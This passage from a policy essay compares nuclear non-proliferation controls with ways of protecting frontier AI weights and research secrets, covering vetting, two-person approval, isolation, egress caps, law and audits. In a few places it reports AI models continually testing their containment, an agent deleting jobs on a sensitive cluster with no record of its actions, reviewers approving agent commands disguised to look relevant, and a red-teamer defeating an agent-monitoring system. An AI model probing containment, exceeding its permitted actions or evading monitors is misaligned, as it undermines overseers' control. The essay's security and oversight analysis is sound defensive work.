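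The prosecutions still had some effect. Urs Tinner spent more than four years in custody, and a broker who has been widely named in the press is of little use to a buyer who needs secrecy. Investigators also learned a good deal about how the network had operated. But a suspended sentence years after the sale is a weak deterrent, especially for someone who has already made millions.

In April 2004 the Security Council tried to close some of the legal gaps with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to criminalise such trade and control its exports. Many states were slow to comply, and the United States increasingly pursued foreign brokers under its own laws. *Going it Alone* (Arnold and Salisbury, 2019) found that American enforcement can disrupt networks hiding abroad, but that it also undermines the resolution by giving other governments less reason to enforce controls themselves.

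### Measures that reduced demand

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Robichaud argues that this is because most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. Alliances, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and sanctions were the main measures that influenced that decision.

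**Alliances.** A country under another's nuclear protection has less need of its own weapons, and its protector can threaten to withdraw that protection. South Korea and Taiwan both began working towards a bomb in the 1970s and stopped under pressure from the United States, on which they depended for their defence. The Soviet Union kept its own allies from developing nuclear weapons. Koch's thesis supports the idea that security matters. Across all countries since 1939, she found that having a nuclear rival was one of the two strongest influences on a government's decision to start a weapons programme. Britain and France are obvious exceptions to the alliance argument, since they built their bombs as American allies, partly because they did not want to rely on American protection.

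A government that gives up nuclear weapons wants to know that its neighbours will do the same. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets each of them make a public promise that inspectors can partly check. Its members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely, which Scheinman (2021) ranks among the main successes of a decade that also produced the Additional Protocol and tighter supplier lists. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991.

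A sceptic can reply that states without nuclear ambitions were always the most likely to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all signed it and then broke their obligations. Kaplow found some evidence that the promise matters in an analysis of weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010. Members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more recent violations by others, as one would expect if governments restrain themselves partly because others do. One country's violation can therefore weaken restraint elsewhere.

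**Sanctions.** Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions work better as a threat than as a punishment. Since the late 1970s, American law has made the threat credible, so governments that depend on American trade or aid have a reason never to start a nuclear weapons program. The United States then ends up imposing sanctions mainly on governments that expected them and went ahead anyway. If so, the poor reputation sanctions earned by failing to stop Pakistan and North Korea overlooks most of their successes. The threat also has to be believable, but the United States waived sanctions on Pakistan during the Soviet war in Afghanistan because it needed the country's help.

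These measures probably do more than secrecy to explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons today. About two dozen non-nuclear states keep some ability to build a bomb, by Robichaud's count, and Kemp told MIT News that most of the countries that developed centrifuges stopped short of a weapon. If secrecy were the main barrier, nearly every state able to build a bomb would have one. Sweden and Italy, for example, remained without the bomb for reasons other than failed spying or smuggling.

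But supply and demand are hard to separate. Export controls and inspections also affect demand, because a government is more likely to give up a programme that is slow, expensive and at risk of exposure. The other strong influence in Koch's study was experience with nuclear reactors, which suggests that a country's capabilities affect its goals. Secrecy and controls also mattered more for the few governments that wanted the bomb badly. Bhutto had said Pakistanis would eat grass or leaves to get it, and no alliance or treaty on offer was likely to change his mind.

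Governments' restraint can also weaken. Gaddafi lost power and was killed in 2011 after a rebellion with NATO air support, and North Korea said this showed the folly of disarming. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia and others, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In 2014, Kemp cited the Arab rebellions and Ukraine as events that could make governments think again about nuclear weapons.

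### Cases missing from the record

The known cases can't show what share of attempts each measure stopped, because three kinds of case are largely missing from the record.

Many failed attempts never became public. A buyer who is refused an export licence may give up before anyone discovers what the goods were for. Suppose ten governments look for centrifuge parts, and eight give up after a few refusals. The other two persist and build plants that are later discovered. A historian working from the known cases would conclude that export controls failed every time, although they had worked in eight of the ten. Miller argues that the same bias affects judgments about sanctions.

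Undetected networks bias the record in the other direction by making the countermeasures look more effective than they were. North Korea helped Syria build a reactor, and the world learned of it only after Israel bombed it in 2007. South Africa built six bombs in secret and confirmed their existence only in 1993, after dismantling them. In 1985, an outside observer could at most have strongly suspected that the country was nuclear-armed. Other suppliers may have stopped trading without ever being detected.

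Governments also keep many of their successes secret and choose which to reveal. In May 2005 Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, said that the United States and ten partners had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in nine months, but she gave almost no details, so there is no way to tell whether those efforts stopped important cargoes or minor ones. The BBC China case became public because Libya gave up its programme and because the story reflected well on the agencies involved. Governments are much less likely to disclose an operation that failed or one whose source is still in place.

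Researchers can't calculate how far these biases cancel out. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) found little hard evidence on whether export controls in general achieve their aims, even though governments have used them for decades. The best evidence comes from following one programme closely, as Koch did with Pakistan, or from comparing what governments did before and after a rule changed. Such studies can show that a measure delayed someone and roughly how, but not how many others it stopped.

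## Which countermeasures can protect weights and algorithmic secrets

Most governments have given up nuclear weapons by treaty, but no treaty requires them to give up frontier AI, so for now developers have to rely mostly on making their models hard to steal. Each of the main nuclear controls has a rough equivalent for AI, and most of the equivalents protect weights better than algorithmic secrets.

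| Nuclear control | Nearest equivalent for AI | Use for weights | Use for algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and need-to-know | Repeated background checks; access only while a task requires it | High, since few people need the file | Moderate, since researchers work by sharing ideas |
| Two-person rule | A second employee approves access | High | Low |
| Physical isolation | Networks with no outside connection, in guarded buildings | High | Moderate, since staff go home |
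| Accounting for material | Records of access and of outgoing data | Moderate | Low |
| Export licences | Licences to send weights abroad, which the US dropped in 2025 | Low against theft | Low |
| Inspection | Audits and practice attacks | Moderate | Moderate |

### Anthropic's list and the SL5 standard

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten controls that protect the weights of its stronger models:

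- A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights.
- Staff log in with physical security keys, and only from devices that Anthropic manages. Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks even if the login is valid.
- Employees' devices run only software that Anthropic has approved in advance.
- An egress limit slows any large transfer out of sensitive systems. Other rules stop anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the protected area, and divisions between networks make it harder for an intruder in one to reach the next.
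- A central system collects logs and looks for unusual activity.

The measures Anthropic announced in May 2025 already included egress limits and two-party approval. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same ten controls but redacts caveats on six of them. The redactions are sensible because a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but they also prevent outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

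The SL5 standard is much more demanding. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what a company would need to withstand the top operations of the most capable states. They belong to a non-profit task force whose participants include decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators, chip providers and government representatives, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first draft, from March 2026, concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The standard is voluntary. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

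### Vetting and need-to-know

The SL5 standard requires employers to repeat the checks they make at hiring, because those can miss a later change of mind, as may have happened with Khan. It sorts jobs into five levels, with checks every 18 months for staff with the least access and every 13 months for those with the most. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the American government's security clearance form, and staff in the top two levels and their referees are also interviewed. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Under those rules, Ding's company in China would have been a problem for him at Google regardless of what he copied.

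But a private employer cannot consult intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, and leave open whether it is strong enough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who helped write RAND's 2024 report, proposes that government agencies develop the screening, with changes to employment law where necessary. Nevo cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. US law already lets nuclear power station owners send employees' fingerprints to the FBI for criminal record checks.

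The need-to-know rule limits what people can see after they have passed the checks. For AI developers, the main equivalent is to reduce standing access, meaning permissions that stay on even when nobody is using them. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. The cut included automated accounts, which matter because AI agents use them. OpenAI was also reducing standing privileges in its research systems, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

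These cuts help less against insiders than they seem to. Anthropic says its controls do not cover "sophisticated insiders", which the February report defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. An employee who loses persistent access but can still request temporary access remains in that category, and the main obstacle is then whoever has to approve the request.

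Need-to-know rules are harder to apply to research because researchers rely on each other's results. But a developer can at least restrict access to the few secrets that would save a rival the most time, such as a method that has worked at full scale, and leave the rest of its research fairly open to its own staff.

### The two-person rule

Armed forces do not leave one person alone with a nuclear weapon, so a thief among the guards would need an accomplice. Suppose one employee in a thousand would steal model weights given the chance. If access required two employees picked at random, and their intentions were independent, the chance that both would steal is one in a million. The real benefit is smaller because a state could recruit two people who work together, but finding and handling two recruits is harder and riskier for the state than handling one.

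The second person also has to pay attention. Anthropic's February report describes employees who had to approve commands written by an AI coding agent. Their review seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a bad command look relevant, probably because nearly every command they saw was harmless. The same could happen to a manager who approves 50 routine requests a day. Two-party approval should therefore work best for rare actions, such as copying a complete set of weights.

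The SL5 standard applies the two-person rule to rooms as well as files. Two authorised people must be present at all times in the protected areas, and anyone below the top level needs an escort. For operations on the weights, at least one must be a designated custodian. The standard suggests enforcing this by splitting a cryptographic key, so that neither person can act alone even if the other isn't watching.

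The rule does little to protect algorithmic secrets. A developer can require a second approval before anyone copies research files in bulk, but it cannot require one for every conversation employees have with each other or with friends at other companies.

### Physical isolation

In October 2026 OpenAI said it would no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). The decision followed a series of incidents, and OpenAI attributed it to the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure (IANS, *Rogue AI threat*, 2026). In November the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

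OpenAI did this mainly to keep its models in, but a system with fewer outside connections is also harder for a thief to reach. In a related step, Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Neither measure isolates a system completely, since a company can still allow particular connections.

The SL5 standard would allow no connection to outside networks. A company would do its most sensitive research on a separate network, which could link several buildings. Inside that network, the weights would sit in smaller "weight enclaves" that run only tested and approved code.

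**Buildings.** The rooms would follow US government rules for spaces where officials handle classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, usually without windows, and people enter through two interlocking doors. Nobody may bring in a phone or any other wireless device. Shielding keeps equipment from leaking information through its electrical emissions. Each weight enclave would have to fit in one building. If a transfer between buildings exceeded the egress limit, a courier would carry it on encrypted storage devices.

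Suitable chips would take longer to obtain. Under the standard, an AI chip must keep the weights encrypted until they are inside the chip, run only approved code and resist physical tampering. Current commercial chips do not do all of this. Manufacturers would have to include these features at the design stage, years before developers could install the chips, so developers can't wait for an emergency to request them.

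The requirements for suppliers address the weakness that let Khan in through FDO. A company would keep a list of its suppliers, assess them continuously and write its security rules into their contracts. Suppliers would have to pass those rules on to their own subcontractors. The company would also inspect important hardware for tampering and counterfeits. It would encrypt links between buildings with devices from two different makers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

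Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance link can be made safe from a capable state. If none can, companies may be unable to spread a training run over several sites. They also acknowledge that outside data has to enter the isolated network, that nobody can yet reliably detect material designed to corrupt a model, and that suitable chips may not arrive in time. Their draft leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned models to later versions, although its main intended user is an AI developer approaching automated research.

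Isolation protects algorithmic secrets better than the other technical measures do because it covers research code and documents as well as weights. However, researchers who work in an isolated facility will still remember the important results when they leave.

### Accounting for copies

An enrichment plant tracks its uranium much as a shop tracks its stock. The operator takes the amount at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out and compares the result with a measurement. A plant that starts with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 30 should hold 90. If the operator measures 87, either three kilograms are missing or a measurement is wrong, and someone has to find out which.

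If a developer keeps four authorised copies of a model and a thief makes a fifth, the developer will still count four, so counting copies won't reveal the theft.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a very sensitive computing cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this because nobody was recording what the agent did. If the agent had copied something instead, nothing would have been missing, and there would have been no record of the copying.

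A developer can still keep a register of authorised copies. The register would not reveal a stolen copy, but it would help the developer avoid the Swiss government's mistake of forgetting a copy in an archive. The developer can also record who opens the weights and how much data leaves each system. These records track movements instead of stock, and they depend on good monitoring because the next count will not reveal a movement that was missed.

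Encryption may be the best substitute for inventory counts. If the weights are readable only inside particular chips, a thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it without the key. The developer then has to guard the keys and the chips that hold them. Because the chips are physical objects, a count can reveal that one is missing.

None of this works for an algorithmic secret, because a developer can't count the people who understand a training method, although it can count the documents that describe it.

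### What an egress limit can stop

An egress limit takes advantage of the size of the weights. Take a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The file is 10¹² bytes, or about one terabyte. Suppose the protected system can send out at most one megabyte, or 10⁶ bytes, a second. Then:

- the weights need 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 1,000,000 seconds to leave, which is about 11.6 days;
- a research note of 100 kilobytes needs a tenth of a second.

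The cap in this example is illustrative. Anthropic has not published its own, and Thiergart and colleagues leave the figure open because it depends on the model's size and the expected attacker. If the cap were ten times lower, the note would take one second to send out and the weights would take about 116 days, which is longer than many stolen models would stay ahead of free ones.

The limit also gives defenders time to respond. OpenAI gives 35 seconds as the time for a halt order. If a system could stop all output within 35 seconds of an alarm, then at one megabyte a second it would let out 35 megabytes, which is 0.0035 per cent of the model, or 350 research notes.

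Anthropic says its limit on outbound bandwidth makes a large theft slower and easier to detect. The SL5 standard goes further and calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attempt. Hardware enforcement is worth having because every other control depends on somebody noticing a problem, and people often failed to do so in the nuclear cases.

The method works only if the weights are much larger than everything else that has to leave. One megabyte a second is enough for roughly 200,000 tokens, which is plenty for a research team. A popular chatbot that answered 10,000 requests a second with 300 tokens each would need about 14 megabytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in about 20 hours. Egress limits therefore suit a model that a company uses internally better than one it sells to the public. The standard suggests sending out only final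 answers, without the model's intermediate reasoning, which reduces the traffic and would also give distillers less to learn from.

Egress limits protect weights well but do little to protect algorithmic secrets. Such a secret can fit in a few pages of notes, and any cap low enough to block those would also stop researchers from working.

### Export licences and legal duties

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have required companies to get a licence before sending some model weights abroad. The requirement was only for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and companies based in the United States and close allies were exempt. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. The withdrawal fitted the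 Trump administration's wider effort to remove obstacles to AI innovation, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes.

The rule would have done little to prevent theft, because thieves would not apply for a licence. It would mainly have affected lawful transfers, such as a developer placing a copy of its weights in a foreign partner's data centre. Controlling those transfers is still useful, because Meta and Mistral both had models leak through people they had chosen to share them with. But the threshold would have become outdated. By Kaplan's account, most of the 2026 Claude models fall below it, so the rule would have missed several of the models most worth protecting.

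No federal law sets a minimum level of security for a private developer's weights. Congress has introduced plenty of AI bills, but there has been limited movement towards passing them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observes. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes the three main proposals before Congress at the start of December, none of which was law:

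- The revised *FRONTIER Act* sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would presumably leave the level of weight security to each company.
- The *MONITOR Act* would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A regulator could look at security then, but a thief may take the model before release.
- The *SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be better placed than anyone else outside the company to see whether it was protecting its weights.

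None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California's SB 53 would remain in force. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their security methods for unreleased weights. A company that breaks its published rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law sets no minimum standard for those rules, so a developer could in principle comply by publishing weak ones. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and if California counts operations as Kaplan does, some leading models may fall below that threshold.

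The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes that a model is in this class if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The accompanying voluntary code asks companies to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The code does not specifically require protection against foreign governments, and it exempts a closed model once a more capable one is freely downloadable.

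OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with the Californian law and the European code. METR (2025) has published a template framework that other developers can fill in and adapt. These documents make it easier to hold a company to its commitments, most of which the company still chooses itself.

Algorithmic secrets have even less legal protection. In the United States, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company. An AI developer can rely only on trade secret law and its contracts with staff. Under the SL5 standard, developers would restrict what their most trusted employees do after leaving, but California generally does not let employers stop people from joining a competitor.

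### Inspection

Nuclear inspectors check on governments that may be cheating, but an AI developer doesn't want its model stolen, so an auditor is more likely to find neglect than deception. Nevo argues that companies will neglect security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

In early 2026, an outside tester on METR's staff spent three weeks trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since repaired. Nevo wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to run such exercises every quarter against strategically important AI systems, using methods that commercial testers can't reproduce. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would have required independent audits of large developers, according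 to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

An auditor who looks only at the systems a developer lists could repeat the mistake of the inspectors in Iraq before 1991 and miss an old copy of the weights on a forgotten machine. The SL5 draft is weaker still, because it lets a company's own chief security officer certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues question whether that provides meaningful assurance, and the fact that KRL's guards reported to Khan is a good reason to think it doesn't.

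### Lost productivity

Strict security slows research. Inside a weight enclave, nobody could write and run code interactively, because every program would have to be tested and cryptographically signed first. Researchers are used to changing a few lines and rerunning their code within minutes.

Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how much work lesser measures take. In April 2026 it began a company-wide security effort, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigning some researchers, and pausing most new features and products. Most teams had finished by early summer. The disruption was large but temporary, and the company still doesn't claim it can stop a state attacker.

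Nevo proposes building the tools for SL5 now and deciding later whether to use them, so that work need not slow down until a model is important enough to justify it. The SL5 standard also applies its strictest rules only to the enclaves and lets researchers run experiments more freely elsewhere on the isolated network. This seems a reasonable compromise, but the task force aims for six months between the decision and full protection, which could be as long as the whole American lead over China. A developer that waited until a model was obviously worth stealing could lose it before the enclave was ready.

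A legal minimum for security at every developer would remove the penalty for being the first to slow down, at least among companies under the same law. It would not bind foreign rivals, but they would have to do more research themselves if they could no longer steal it.

### Open safety research

Secrecy can also make AI less safe. Outside researchers find faults that a developer has missed or would prefer not to publish, and some of their work, such as studying how a model reaches its answers, requires the weights. If only vetted employees have access to the weights, the public has to rely more on the developer's own claims.

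The SL5 standard allows this kind of research inside the enclaves, so a developer could let vetted outsiders run approved experiments there and publish the results without taking a copy of the weights. Many other studies only need query access to a model, or can use open-weight models, which these controls don't affect. But the developer would still decide who gets in, and it may not choose its harshest critics. An independent body would solve much of this problem if it could select the researchers and settle disputes over what they may publish. Safety methods need separate treatment, because keeping them as algorithmic secrets protects the developer's lead but leaves everyone else's models less safe.

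### Discrimination in vetting

Vetting staff for loyalty can easily turn into screening them by nationality. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. The Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to pursue economic espionage and ended it in 2022, after several cases against academics collapsed and critics accused the programme of treating people of Chinese descent as suspects. A developer that drove such researchers away would harm its own work, and some of them might join the rival it was worried about.

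Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. Hall, Greenglass and Koval were all born in the United States. Khan was a foreigner, but the main failure in his case was that FDO ignored the access rules. It would be fairer, and probably more effective, to judge people on conduct, such as undeclared payments or unexplained downloads, and to let anyone who fails a check see the reasons and appeal.

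A background check depends on records, which may be harder to obtain from China than from the United States, and the SL5 draft has no agreed way to screen people from other countries to the same standard. American law also bars most employers from rejecting people for their national origin, and often for their citizenship. If Congress created exceptions for AI companies, as it has for some national security work, it would need to define them narrowly.

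### Concentration of power

Measures that could stop a state from stealing weights or algorithmic secrets tend to need another government's help. Nevo proposes data centres that the American government would own, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and run in partnership with companies, as it runs its national laboratories. A government that controlled the buildings, guards and clearances could also influence who uses the models. It could reserve the best ones for its own purposes or withdraw clearance from people who objected, and the secrecy that kept out spies would also keep out journalists and courts. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman received a full briefing only after he became president.

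A government can help protect weights without holding them. It can run background checks, share warnings about foreign spies, set standards and test whether companies meet them. Most of Nevo's proposals are of this kind. If weights did have to go into a government building, the company could keep one part of the key and the government the other, which would apply the two-person rule to institutions. Having several companies and sites would also leave more people able to object.

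These safeguards would not remove the danger, because a government can put pressure on a company that holds half a key. But leaving security to the companies concentrates power too. A handful of executives would decide who could use the most capable models, and a foreign government might obtain copies without anyone's consent. The more the government controls, the greater the risk from its involvement, so it makes sense to start with vetting and testing and to move the weights only if a company has shown it can't protect them.
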